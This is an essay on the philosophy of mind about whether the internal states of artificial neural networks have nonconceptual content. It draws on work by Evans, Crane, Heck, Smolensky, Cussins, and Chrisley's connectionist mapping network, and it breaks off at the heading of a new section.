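# Whether neural network representations carry nonconceptual content

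## Conceptual and nonconceptual content

A mental state has nonconceptual content when it represents the world as being a certain way and someone could be in that state without having the concepts needed to describe what it represents. Philosophers developed the idea in the 1980s, mainly to understand human perception, and soon applied it to artificial neural networks, the learning systems behind today's image recognisers and language models. The internal states of these networks seem to carry information about edges, faces or the grammar of a sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether these states have nonconceptual content, conceptual content like that of beliefs, or no content in any serious sense.

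Suppose a person who is no expert on colour looks at two paint chips of almost the same red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) calls the shades red27 and red29. She can see that the chips differ, but she has no concept of either shade, so if someone asks her what colour each chip is, she correctly answers "red" both times. Her experience is more specific than her answers because it represents the chips as having different shades. It would be inaccurate if the chips were identical and a trick of the light made them look different. The content of a state is what the state represents as being so, and to describe the content of her experience, a theorist needs the terms "red27" and "red29", or equivalents, which express concepts she lacks. John McDowell has replied that she does have a suitable concept, the one she would express by saying "that shade",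 and the argument from fine grain largely depends on whether he is right.

### The conceptual constraint

The paint chips seem to break a rule that most philosophers accept for beliefs. Under this rule, called the conceptual constraint, a description of what someone believes or says should use only concepts that person has. For example, someone may believe that her car is in the driveway. We could use particle physics to describe the state of affairs that makes her belief true, but describing her belief in those terms would be wrong, because she doesn't think of her car that way.

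Two ideas support the constraint. The first is that a specification of content should be faithful to how the thinker or perceiver apprehends the world. The second is that how she apprehends the world is determined by the concepts she has. Defenders of nonconceptual content usually keep the first and reject the second. They agree that a description of the woman's experience has to capture how the chips look to her, but they think this includes more than her concepts capture.

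Crane's *The nonconceptual content of experience* (1992) turned this into a definition. A state S has a nonconceptual content P if and only if a subject's being in S does not entail that the subject possesses the concepts that canonically characterise P. The test is whether the state requires the concepts, so a colour scientist's experience of the chip has nonconceptual content even if she has the concept red29, provided she could have had the same experience without it.

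The word "canonically" rules out a technicality. If thinking about Vienna is the same thing as having a certain brain property, then thinking about Vienna would count as nonconceptual, because one can have that property without any concept of it. Crane, following Adrian Cussins, answers that a description of the brain does not show how the world is presented to the thinker, so it is the wrong kind of description to use when deciding whether the thought is nonconceptual.

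Crane rejects the simpler definition that conceptual content has parts and nonconceptual content has none. His example is David Marr's theory of vision, which analyses early visual processing in terms of zero-crossings, roughly the places in an image where brightness changes most sharply. The theory assigns the visual system contents whose parts include representations of zero-crossings, yet nobody needs the concept of a zero-crossing in order to see. Finding structure inside a computational system is therefore not enough to show that the system has concepts.

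### Evans and the three uses of the notion

Gareth Evans introduced the notion of nonconceptual content in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Kelly points out in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* that the phrase "non-conceptual information" first appears in a footnote, where Evans contrasts what the senses deliver with what people learn from the testimony of others. Evans thought of perception, memory and communication as parts of an informational system more basic than judgment and belief. Kelly finds four reasons in the book why perceptual content might be nonconceptual: humans share it with animals that have no beliefs in the full sense, it persists when the perceiver knows it to be false (as in visual illusions), it is tied to dispositions to act, and it is more fine-grained than our concepts. A system could satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others.

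Evans's main example is hearing where a sound comes from. On his account, an auditory state gets spatial content by being linked, in an advantageous way, with behaviour such as turning towards the source. It is not enough that the state varies with the sound's position or that the organism can tell such inputs apart. Evans thought evolution could have produced organisms with such links long before it produced conscious subjects. He held that perceptual information is unconscious at first and becomes conscious experience only when it "serves as the input to a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system". He illustrated this with blindsight, in which people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field yet guess well above chance about what is there.

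Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, think this gets the order of explanation backwards. Perhaps the information in blindsight fails to reach the person's reasoning because she does not experience it. The case is compatible with either order, so it cannot by itself support the general claim that there is no experience without a concept-using system. Most later writers dropped that claim and applied the notion of nonconceptual content directly to conscious perception, so "nonconceptual content" in a recent book on consciousness can mean something rather different from "non-conceptual information" in Evans.

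Conscious perception, with the paint chips as the standard example, is one of three areas where philosophers now use the notion of nonconceptual content. Another is subpersonal processing, which involves states of some part or process within a person rather than of the whole person. Examples include Marr's zero-crossings and the rules of grammar that linguists attribute to speakers who could not state them. An unconscious state can still require concepts, so people's unawareness of these states is not what makes them nonconceptual. Most people's belief that the earth goes round the sun, for instance, is unconscious most of the time, but it requires the concepts *earth* and *sun*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead points to the insulation of subpersonal states. The representation of a zero-crossing operates independently of the person's beliefs and desires, so its content does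 not depend on which concepts she has. McDowell goes further and holds that such states have only "as if" content. His view conflicts with the ordinary practice of cognitive science, though that practice alone does not refute it.

The remaining area is the behaviour of animals and infants. In Renée Baillargeon's 1987 drawbridge experiment, infants watched a screen rotate through 180 degrees until they lost interest. Their interest revived when the screen appeared to pass through an object behind it. The natural explanation is that the infants represented the hidden object as still there and expected it to stop the screen. If infants lack the concepts that this explanation uses, their representation is nonconceptual. The autonomy thesis is the further claim that a creature could have such states without possessing any concepts.

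One account may not cover all three areas, and it is not obvious which of them a neural network resembles. A pattern of activity inside a network looks most like the subpersonal case. But a zero-crossing state belongs to the visual system of a person, who has many concepts of other things, and it is unclear whether a network is or contains anything that corresponds to the person.

### What it takes to have a concept

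Whether the infants' representations are nonconceptual also depends on what counts as a concept. Elizabeth Spelke, who works in the same tradition of research on infant perception, takes this sort of behaviour to show that infants have an early concept of an object. Someone with a stricter definition of a concept can accept the same data and call the representation nonconceptual.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a range of standards for possessing a concept. Under the least demanding, a thinker has the concept of an F if she can tell Fs from non-Fs. A richer standard requires her to appreciate the grounds on which one might judge that something is an F. The most demanding requires her to be able to justify and defend that judgment.

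Most proposals fall within this range. Kelly considers the condition that a thinker be able to classify the same thing the same way on different occasions. A person who looks at one table ten times under the same conditions, and calls it a table only some of those times, has a poor claim to the concept *table*. Crane ties concepts to inference. Nobody can have just one belief about cheese, since a person who believes that cheese is nutritious must also believe that it is edible, and concepts are the parts of beliefs that explain why beliefs are connected in this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept as a representation that can figure as a recombinable element in deliberate thought. This definition is related to Evans's generality constraint, the condition that a thinker be able to recombine the parts of her thoughts freely. It excludes some representations that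 sort things into categories. For example, English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but hearing it does not require a representation of /r/ that they can use in deliberate thought. Bermúdez and Macpherson propose a condition near the demanding end of the range. They hold that a concept-user must be sensitive to what justifies an inference, that this takes the ability to give justifications, and that giving justifications is a linguistic activity, so on their view no creature without language has concepts.

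The paint chips show that the same experience can count as conceptual or nonconceptual depending on the standard for having a concept, with no difference in the woman's eyes, her brain or the chip. With the red29 chip in front of her as a sample, she can separate other chips that match it from those that don't. If having a concept only requires telling Fs from non-Fs, she has the concept red29 while she is looking at the chip. Seeing the shade gives her this ability, so she could not have the experience without the concept, and her experience is conceptual. Now suppose the sample is removed and, ten minutes later, she does no better than chance at finding red29 among five neighbouring reds. By Kelly's condition she lacks the concept, and she evidently had the experience without it, so the experience is nonconceptual. It is also nonconceptual by the top standard, since her only defence of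 a judgment that the chip is red29 would be that it looks that way.

Defenders of nonconceptual content have an interest in a demanding standard for having concepts. Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021), in *Nonconceptualism and content independence*, says that the account of concepts must not be too liberal, because if having a concept consisted in being able to discriminate things, babies would have concepts, and babies are among the cases that motivate the view. This explains why the position needs a demanding standard, but it gives no independent reason to think that concepts are that demanding. The choice of standard matters just as much for networks. A program that sorts photographs and outputs only a label meets the lowest standard for every category it sorts reliably but fails the highest by construction, so whether it has concepts depends on the standard used.

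### The state view and the content view

Even if everyone agreed on a standard by which the woman lacks the concept red29, it would still not be clear what follows about her experience. In 2000 the philosopher Richard Heck distinguished two conclusions that earlier writers had tended to conflate.

The state view holds that a person can be in a perceptual state with a given content even if she lacks the concepts that specify the content, but cannot have a belief with that content unless she has them. The content view is stronger and holds that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. If only the state view is true, the woman's experience that the chip is red29 and a colour scientist's belief that it is red29 may have exactly the same content and differ only in that the belief requires a concept.

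In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* (2007), Heck conceded that a popular argument for the content view does not support it. The argument starts from the fact that people can see more shades than they have concepts for. This shows at most that seeing a shade does not require a concept of it, which is the state view. A defender of the content view has to explain what a different kind of content would be, and Heck proposes that it differs in structure. Thinking that a tomato is red draws on two abilities, thinking of the tomato and thinking of a thing as red, and a person who has both can use each in other thoughts. The content of a belief is conceptual in the sense that it has parts corresponding to such abilities.

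Heck's example of content without that structure is a cognitive map, the mental layout of a familiar place that people use to find their way. Someone can have a good cognitive map of Boston and be bad at giving directions. A description containing the same information would have to list the city's spatial relations in some order, and the map doesn't determine that order. A map also has no negation, and no map represents "either this layout or that one", although every belief has a negation and any two beliefs have a disjunction. Heck thinks visual experience is like a map in these respects, and so has nonconceptual content in the stronger sense.

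Two philosophers have argued against accepting the state view without the content view. José Luis Bermúdez asks why beliefs should depend on concepts if perceptions do not. The natural explanation is that they have different kinds of content, but someone who denies the content view cannot give it. He thinks it doesn't help much to say that belief and perception have different functional roles, because that doesn't explain why only one of those roles should require concepts. Josefa Toribio argues that the state view entails the content view. In her view, a specification of content must be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, which depends on its cognitive capacities. A creature that lacks the relevant concepts therefore cannot have a state whose content is made of them.

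Sanhueza Rodríguez answers Bermúdez by defending the functional explanation. Perceptions are ways in which the surroundings affect an organism, so the surroundings can do for perception what concepts do for belief. Sanhueza Rodríguez admits that this is a sketch, but it is at least the kind of explanation that Bermúdez said was missing. Bermúdez's argument therefore looks inconclusive to me, because it is a challenge to provide such an explanation. Toribio's argument is harder to resist for anyone who grants its opening premise about faithfulness. In *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, she also defends the step from the structure of a state to the nature of its content. She argues that if the purpose of ascribing content is to explain what a creature does, then the structure of its representations is relevant to what kind of content they have, because structure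 is part of what explains the behaviour.

### Stalnaker: all content is nonconceptual

Robert Stalnaker rejects the premise about faithfulness. He takes the content of a belief to be the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which the belief is true. To believe that Norman shot Susan is to take the actual world to be one of those in which he did. A set of worlds does not have concepts as parts, and few believers have the concepts that possible-worlds theory uses to specify it. By the test of the conceptual constraint, then, all content is nonconceptual, including that of the most sophisticated beliefs.

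Stalnaker recognises only one kind of content, so the content view, which needs two, cannot be formulated on his account. The state view still can be, because a follower of Stalnaker can say that a subject needs certain concepts to have a belief but not to have a perception. Toribio's entailment does not apply to this position, because her argument starts from the demand for faithfulness.

Treating contents as sets of possible worlds makes them coarse. "Bachelors are unmarried men" and "unmarried men are unmarried men" are true in the same worlds, so they express the same content, although a person might accept one and hesitate over the other. Heck argues that contents should help explain how beliefs bear on one another as well as label them, since enough numbers could serve as labels. Sets of worlds do this for "and", because the worlds where two beliefs are both true are the overlap of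 two sets. However, they do not naturally capture why someone who believes that a is F, and that all Fs are G, tends to conclude that a is G.

On Stalnaker's view, all content is nonconceptual, so any content a neural network's states have is trivially nonconceptual. It remains open whether the network must possess any concepts to be in those states.

### Units, activation vectors and features

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which computes a number called its activation. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

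*activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)*

The *x*'s are the incoming numbers, and the *w*'s are the weights, which set how much each one counts. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness values of an image. Later layers receive the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the output. A deep network is one with many layers.

Training sets a network's weights, so programmers do not choose them by hand. The network processes many examples, and an algorithm measures how far each output is from the desired one, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Large language models learn this way too, commonly by predicting the next piece of a text. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

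The activations of one layer for one input form a list of numbers, the activation vector. A layer of three units might produce (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) for a photograph of a fire engine and (0.9, 0.1, 0.05) for a photograph of a lawn. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and real layers often have thousands of units. A direction in this space is also a list of numbers, such as (0, 0.6, 0.8). How far a vector extends along that direction is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The result is 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86 for the fire engine and 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 for the lawn.

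If, over many pictures, this score rises and falls with the amount of red in the picture, and later layers can use it, the direction is a feature. Later layers can use it easily because each unit computes a weighted sum, so a unit in the next layer with weights 0, 0.6 and 0.8 computes exactly this score. The feature involves two units, and neither is the "red unit" on its own. Some features may have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

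In this example, the activation vector is a vehicle, the computational item that carries the content, if there is any. "Red" is the researcher's word for what the direction tracks, and, as the paint chip example showed, a theorist's description of a state may use concepts that the bearer of the state lacks. The network's states may therefore have nonconceptual content. The vector would represent the picture as containing red, accurately or inaccurately, and the network could be in that state without possessing the concept *red*. Alternatively, at least some network states may be conceptual, because the network meets a reasonable standard for having the concepts and could not be in those states without them.

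It is also possible that network states have no content. Crane is willing to say, in a minimal sense of "content", that the seventy rings of a seventy-year-old tree represent its age, but he notes that others refuse to call this content. Someone could likewise accept every measurement in the example above, and agree that the score rises and falls with the amount of red, but deny that the vector represents anything as being so.

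## The connectionist proposal of Smolensky, Cussins and Chrisley

In the fire-engine example, the direction for red ran across two units, and neither unit stood for red on its own. Such networks interested a few philosophers and cognitive scientists long before today's systems. In the 1980s, a movement called connectionism began to model human thought with small neural networks instead of programs that manipulate symbols by rule. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that the units of these networks represent things finer than ordinary concepts. The philosopher Adrian Cussins (1990), in *The connectionist construction of concepts*, saw the networks as a possible basis for a theory of nonconceptual content. Ron Chrisley, of the University of Sussex, then used a small network to study how such content might develop into concepts.

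### Units below the level of concepts

A beginner in physics solves a problem by consciously applying rules such as the conservation of energy, one step at a time, while an expert often sees the answer without working through the steps. Smolensky attributes the beginner's performance to a "conscious rule interpreter", which follows rules stated in words, and the expert's to an "intuitive processor", which also handles perception, fluent speech and practised movement. Most cognitive scientists of the time assumed that the intuitive processor also follows rules, but unconsciously, and that the symbols in those rules stand for the same things as the words people use to think about the task. Connectionists had come to doubt this because programs based on it were brittle and because, in many areas, it seemed impractical to put expert knowledge into rules. Smolensky wanted to state the alternative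 clearly enough for others to assess it, and did not try to prove the assumption false.

In Smolensky's alternative, the state of the intuitive processor at any moment is a vector of activations, and its knowledge lies in the weights. Patterns of activity over many units carry the meanings of everyday concepts. Each unit takes part in many such patterns and stands for something finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe the task. He calls the activities of single units subsymbols, and the level at which they operate subconceptual.

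Smolensky argues that the units in a network need more complicated meanings than the symbols in a symbolic program, because the operations on them are simpler. A symbolic program gives its symbols simple meanings, such as *coffee* or *cup*, and can perform operations of any complexity on them. A unit in a network only adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed function. If each unit also had the meaning of an ordinary word, the network could do little more than spread activation from a word to its associates, which Smolensky thinks is too weak for answering questions or judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

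Smolensky's example is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in 1986 to turn the root form of an English verb into its past tense. Someone describing the task would talk about the words "go" and "went". The network represents "go" as a large pattern over features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Few people who use these words have ever thought about frontalness. Rumelhart and McClelland chose what the units stood for, adapting the features from existing linguistic theory. In other networks, learning determines what the units between input and output respond to, and researchers have to work out afterwards what, if anything, those units stand for.

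### Coffee with and without the cup

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988) that the states of a network lack the recombinable parts that thoughts have. Smolensky answers with an example that Pylyshyn had suggested in a debate in 1984. He finds a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its vector for a cup without coffee from its vector for a cup with coffee. In the table, 1 means that a unit for the feature is active. The first six features are Smolensky's. The last two extend his example to a can of ground coffee, for which he gives no values.

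| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without | Difference | Can with coffee | Can without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
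| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown granules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Metal cylinder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cup gives the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for coffee, and the can gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The two vectors share only the burnt smell. Neither is more correct as the network's representation of coffee, and a coffee tree or a man with coffee would yield different vectors again. The division into parts is also rough, because brown liquid touching porcelain belongs only to the coffee and the cup together.

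Smolensky concludes that a network has a family of coffee vectors. Because they resemble one another, later processing treats them similarly. In a symbolic program, the symbol *coffee* is the same in every expression and its context is the other symbols around it, whereas in a network the context changes the vector itself.

So coffee may have no single, context-free vehicle. The vectors could still have the same content, since a vehicle can vary while its content stays fixed, as when different people write the word "coffee" by hand. Smolensky calls each vector the network's symbol for coffee in a given context, which suggests that he takes them all to be about coffee. He also admits that the features in the example are coarser than they should be. Anyone can think about hot liquid, so the example is better at illustrating how context affects a pattern than at illustrating units with meanings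 below the level of concepts.

Smolensky also needed an account of how patterns of activity come to represent anything, and he based it on goals. In his sense, a steady intake of food is a goal for a cockroach, whether or not the cockroach has intentions. A cognitive system keeps meeting many such goals across many environments, which a river or a thermostat cannot do. Its internal states represent the environment accurately to the extent that it meets its goals. If the goal is to predict missing information, a state is accurate to the extent that it leads to correct predictions. Smolensky accepts that nobody can in general trace a failure to one state, because each state works only as part of a large causal system. This makes it hard to say that a single vector misrepresents something.

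### Cussins on content and ability

Cussins wanted a theory of content to suit the kind of network Smolensky had described. He calls a property conceptual, relative to a theory, if the theory's canonical description of it uses only concepts that an organism must have in order to have the property, and nonconceptual if the description uses concepts that the organism need not have. Thinking of someone as a bachelor is a conceptual property, because its description uses the concepts *unmarried* and *man*, and nobody can think of someone as a bachelor without them. Being able to catch a ball is a nonconceptual property. A psychologist might describe the skill in terms of angles and acceleration, but a dog can have it without either concept.

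Conceptual content then consists of conceptual properties, and nonconceptual content consists of nonconceptual properties. These definitions do not determine which properties are contents. Digesting food, for example, is a nonconceptual property, since an animal can do it without the concept of an enzyme, but digestion does not represent anything. Cussins therefore needed a positive account of nonconceptual content.

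The prevailing account came from logic. A logical language has syntactic rules for combining and transforming symbols, and a semantics that assigns an object to each name and a property to each predicate. Symbolic programs follow this pattern. Cussins argues that it supports only "conceptualist" explanations, which model the mind in terms of relations among concepts and between concepts and the organism's sensors and effectors. The simplest meaningful symbols in such a program already stand for objects and properties, so they function as concepts. A theorist can explain how *coffee* combines with *hot* and which sensor readings activate *coffee*, but not what having the concept *coffee* consists in, because the model contains nothing simpler that has content. Describing the computer's circuits would not help, because such a description leaves out content.

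A defender of symbolic programs could reply that logic does not require the simplest symbols to stand for everyday things. A programmer can introduce a symbol for one of Marr's zero-crossings, so symbolic programs can have finer units than Cussins's criticism suggests. However, the symbol would still get its meaning by being assigned to something in the world, and Cussins wants to explain how an organism comes to represent a world at all.

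Cussins (1992), in *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, explains his alternative using the example of someone who sees a coffee mug and thinks it is full. The mug and the liquid in it determine whether she is right, and Cussins places them in the realm of reference. She can also reach for the mug, follow it as it moves and notice changes in it. These abilities, and the bodily mechanisms behind them, belong to what he calls the realm of embodiment. He credits Evans with seeing that a theorist can specify the content of her thought by referring to these abilities, even though she is thinking about the mug, not her abilities.

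Cussins holds that the realm of reference determines whether a content is correct, while the realm of embodiment determines its cognitive significance, meaning the way it presents the mug to the woman. The truth of her thought therefore does not depend on her skills, since the mug is full or not whether or not she can pick it up. He adds that the content is not itself an ability, just as the content of a thought about a mug is not a mug. The abilities specify the content because they are available to her in experience, as knowledge of how to act on the mug.

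The resulting content is nonconceptual by Cussins's definition, because a theorist describes the abilities in terms that the perceiver need not understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this account with Christopher Peacocke's "scenario content", which does not define content by ability. Cussins also requires that the abilities be available to the perceiver in experience, which makes his account harder to apply to a machine. He uses "experience" broadly, for perceiving, exploring and other kinds of animal practice, so the condition may not require consciousness in any demanding sense. But a program that sorts stored photographs does not explore anything, and it is unclear what it would mean for such a program to have an ability available in experience.

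### How abilities could become concepts

Most theories since the logician Gottlob Frege have explained thought first, in terms of truth, and experience afterwards. Cussins reverses the order and tries to build thought out of nonconceptual experience. He hopes this will explain how a creature could acquire its first concepts and how people move between ways of conceptualising a problem, which he considers a large part of intelligence. He anticipates the objection that without a standard of truth there is no representation to start from. According to this objection, a practice that does not aim at truth might be mere physiology, just as chess without the aim of winning is only the movement of pieces. He answers that a significant kind of representation can exist before there is a distinction between a thought and its object, and that a theory can explain how the distinction arises.

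On Cussins's account, concepts develop as abilities become independent of perspective, and the model case is finding one's way. A young rat, for example, might be able to reach a food store only from its nest, by a fixed series of turns. If someone moved the rat a few metres, it would be lost. Its ability depends on its perspective, which here means its starting point. With more exploration, it learns to reach the store from the stream, then from the far side of the field, and then when a fallen branch blocks the usual path. The more starting points it can use, the less its ability depends on any one of them, and the more reason we have to describe it as representing a place that stays put while the rat moves around.

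The account leaves open how much independence is enough. A critic could grant that the rat now has a much better skill but deny that it has a thought, which would have parts it could use in other thoughts. In the 1992 paper, Cussins set out only to show that a theory of this kind is possible and did not argue that it is true. He had also changed his mind about the theory's foundations. Unlike the 1990 theory, he says, the later one takes neither the mind nor the world for granted in explaining the other.

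### Chrisley's mapping network

Chrisley built a network, the Connectionist Navigational Map, to study this change from perspective-dependent to more objective representation, and reported results from it in 1993. Chrisley and Holland (1994), in *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology*, used roughly the same set-up and corrected the earlier conclusions. A simulated agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid. It always faces north and can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells. In each cell it senses a string of four binary digits, such as 1001. There are 81 cells and only 16 possible strings, so the agent often senses the same string in different cells.

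The network predicts what the agent would sense if it made a given move. Its first part, *T*, takes a location code, which is the activation vector of five units, together with a code for the move, and produces a new location code. The second part, *D*, turns the new code into four predicted digits:

*predicted sensation = D(T(location code, move))*

The new location code is then the input for the next step. If *a* is the code for the starting cell, the prediction for a step north followed by a step east is *D(T(T(a, north), east))*. Chrisley and Holland never gave the network the agent's current sensation as input, so that the network would have to track the agent's position with its own codes.

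Training begins with a journey of roughly thirty moves that starts and ends at a cell called home. The agent stores each move and the sensation that followed it, and the network learns from this record without further travel. The home cell gets an arbitrary code. The network runs through the recorded moves and produces a location code and a prediction after each one. Training adjusts the weights of *T* and *D* to bring the predictions closer to the recorded sensations. After six passes, the program recomputes the series of location codes with the new weights, and the process repeats. The network needed 16,330 passes on average to learn a route. It never receives the coordinates of any cell, so training shapes its codes only by how well they help it predict sensations.

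When a route crosses itself, the agent visits the same cell twice. The network typically uses different codes for the two visits, because each code depends on the steps that led there. In 1993 Chrisley reported that in many cases training made the two codes functionally equivalent, so that they led to the same predictions. The network could then apply what it had learned from one visit to the other, and correctly predict the results of paths that the agent had never taken. A memorised list of moves and sensations could not do this. Chrisley took the result as a sign that the codes now depended more on the place and less on the route.

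Andy Holland then found that the codes also converged for different cells with the same digits. As Chrisley and Holland explain, *D* has to give the same output for both cells, which is easiest if their codes are similar. The convergence that had looked like recognition of a place could therefore be a by-product of cells having the same digits.

They illustrate the difference with a practical joke. While a speaker is out of a lecture theatre in Skövde, Sweden, the audience redecorates it to look like one he knows in Brighton. When he returns, he wonders why the room now looks like the one in Brighton, not how he got to Brighton. A network that merges the codes of similar cells cannot make this distinction.

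Chrisley and Holland therefore asked which journeys would lead the network to use one code for each place. They call a representation of a cell systematic if the network uses the same code, or one that functions in the same way, whenever the agent is in that cell and only then. They compared codes by the sensations the network predicted from each for the present cell and its eight neighbours. The distance between two code vectors turned out to be a poor guide to how similarly they functioned in the network. In one case, a code was closer to a second code (0.74) than to a third (0.87), but its predictions matched the second's for only four of the eight moves and the third's for five.

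The experiment used two cells with the digits 1001 and seven kinds of route, each of which visited both cells four times. The systematicity score was the average agreement between codes for the same cell minus the average agreement between codes for different cells. Routes that always entered a cell from one direction and left it in several scored highest. A constant approach helps to produce a constant code, and varied exits require the network to predict the different surroundings of the two cells, which it cannot do if their codes are the same. Routes that entered from several directions and always left in one scored lowest. Their scores were below zero, which means that codes for different cells agreed more than codes for the same cell. Chrisley and Holland had predicted both results, but they also expected routes with varied entries and varied exits to come second, and these came near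 the bottom.

On the best routes, the network did what Chrisley had originally hoped. If the agent had gone south from a cell on one visit and east on another, the network could predict the result of either move on either visit. This is evidence that a network can develop something close to a code for a place. The evidence comes from one small grid with one route of each kind, and it also shows that such codes depend on a suitable route.

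Even the best codes fell short of an objective map. They let the network recombine steps that the agent had already taken, but Chrisley and Holland did not show that it could work out new ones. Suppose the agent has gone one step east, one south and one west from a cell, but has never gone directly south from it. Anyone with a map can see that both routes lead to the same cell. Chrisley and Holland listed this kind of inference as future work. They also doubted that the network could ever be completely systematic, because small differences between codes tend to grow with repeated applications of *T*. They added that people without external aids such as written symbols may not be completely systematic either.

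This is why Chrisley calls the content of such codes pre-objective. A way of representing something is objective if, for example, it presents the thing as able to exist while nobody perceives it. Pre-objective representation is about the world but does not present the world as independent of the subject. The researchers think of a cell as the one at (5, 5), but the network's codes usually mix information about the cell with information about how the agent got there and what it sensed. Nothing in the network distinguishes a cell that continues to exist from a cell that the agent happens to be in.

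Chrisley's *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994) uses "pre-objective" and "nonconceptual" for the same kind of content and argues that a "that"-clause, the usual way of specifying content, does not work for it. The clause in "she believes that the shop is north of the station", for example, uses the concepts *shop*, *north* and *station*. Chrisley thinks theorists should specify nonconceptual content by describing the embodied system that has it. For the mapping network, a theorist could describe a code by the moves it takes as input and the predictions it leads to, which is also how Chrisley and Holland compare codes.

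### From "subsymbolic" to "nonconceptual"

Smolensky's description of networks does not by itself show that their states have nonconceptual content. He says that the units stand for things finer than the concepts of the task, but whether a state's content is nonconceptual depends on which concepts the network must possess to be in that state. Crane's definition does not mention how fine the parts of a representation are, and neither do three other standard definitions quoted in *Concept Possession Isn’t Good Enough*, a post on a philosophy blog.

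Smolensky's term "subconceptual" is relative to a task, so a content can be finer than the concepts used in a task and still be conceptual. The roundedness of a vowel is subconceptual for someone conjugating verbs, because it is finer than the words "go" and "went", but a phonetician's belief that a vowel is rounded requires the concept of a rounded vowel.

Nonconceptual content does not require subsymbolic units either. A network with one unit for each English word, the kind of network Smolensky rejects, has a *coffee* unit that is not subconceptual. But if the network only passes activation from *coffee* to *cup* and *tea*, there is little reason to think it possesses the concept *coffee*, and any content the unit has would be nonconceptual. A symbolic program that finds edges using symbols for zero-crossings would be another example, and it has no units at all. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly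 argue that the existence of subconceptual features does not settle whether the mind is a symbolic system or a connectionist one.

The argument also needs the premise that the network can be in the relevant states without possessing the concepts that canonically characterise them. This premise is close to the definition of nonconceptual content, so anyone who simply assumes it has assumed the conclusion. Supporting it requires a standard for having a concept and a reason to think either that the network does not meet the standard or that its states do not depend on meeting it.

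Smolensky's distinction between the two processors suggests such a premise, though he never states one, since he was not writing about nonconceptual content in the philosophers' sense. If concepts are what people use in conscious, rule-guided thought, an English speaker can say "went" without the concept of frontalness, and the content of the relevant units in her would be nonconceptual. The argument covers only units. On Smolensky's view, whole patterns of activity have the meaning of conscious concepts, so a pattern for coffee could carry conceptual content even though its parts are subsymbolic. The argument also works less well for the past-tense network than for the speaker. The network has no conscious thought, so by this standard it has no concepts, and any content in it is nonconceptual whether its units stand for words or for features of sound.

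Cussins gets the premise from his theory of content. If abilities specify a content, and an organism can have the abilities without the concepts a theorist uses to describe them, then the organism can have the content without those concepts. This argument supports the premise, but the units play no part in it. A robot that ran on a symbolic program and had the same abilities would seem to have the same nonconceptual content. Cussins's case for connectionism is better understood as a claim about explanation. Learning in a network can gradually make an ability less dependent on perspective, whereas the symbolic models he criticises start with concepts already in place. His theory is also of little help with the past-tense network, which has no surroundings to act in.

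Chrisley supports the premise with a strict standard for having concepts and an experiment. To have a concept of a place, a system must represent the place as independent of its own route and present sensations. The mapping network's scores are good evidence that it is far from doing this, and so lacks concepts of places by this standard. The conclusion could be different by the lowest standard, which requires only telling Fs from non-Fs. After the best routes, the network's codes largely separate one 1001 cell from the other, which by that standard is close to having a concept of each.

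The experiment also cannot show that the codes represent space. Chrisley and Holland acknowledge that the task resembles learning a formal grammar, in which a network learns which letter can follow which. They think adding sensations shared by different places begins to justify talk of spatial representation. On Smolensky's account of meaning, the codes would be accurate because they lead to correct predictions. But the codes of a network that predicts letters would be accurate in the same sense, so successful prediction alone cannot make a code represent a place.

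The mapping network does suggest a looser connection between subsymbolic processing and nonconceptual content. In a symbolic program, linking one symbol to a sensation places no constraint on what the programmer can link to another symbol. In Chrisley's network, similar codes tend to lead to similar predictions, so learning about one visit affects what the network predicts on others. Its codes can therefore function more or less alike, and a network can be partway to having a single code for a place. If concepts develop by degrees, as Cussins and Chrisley believe, networks are well suited to studying the intermediate stages, although a network could also pass through all of them and end up with concepts.

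A more general argument would cover every connectionist network. *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* argues that the everyday idea of a thinker who has concepts and draws inferences supports the hypothesis of a language of thought, an inner code with sentence-like structure. It also argues that connectionism is opposed to this hypothesis. If both claims are right, connectionist networks have no concepts in the everyday sense, and any content they have is nonconceptual. The argument depends on the claim that networks lack sentence-like structure. If the human brain is a network of the same kind, the argument implies that people have no concepts either.

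## Whether network states have content at all

A network's states can have nonconceptual content only if they have content at all. Machine-learning researchers routinely call activation vectors "representations", but this does little to show that the vectors have content. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that researchers often use the word for any pattern of activity that correlates with a feature of the input, and by that standard Crane's tree rings are representations too. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more than correlation before they call something a representation.

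### What a theory of content must explain

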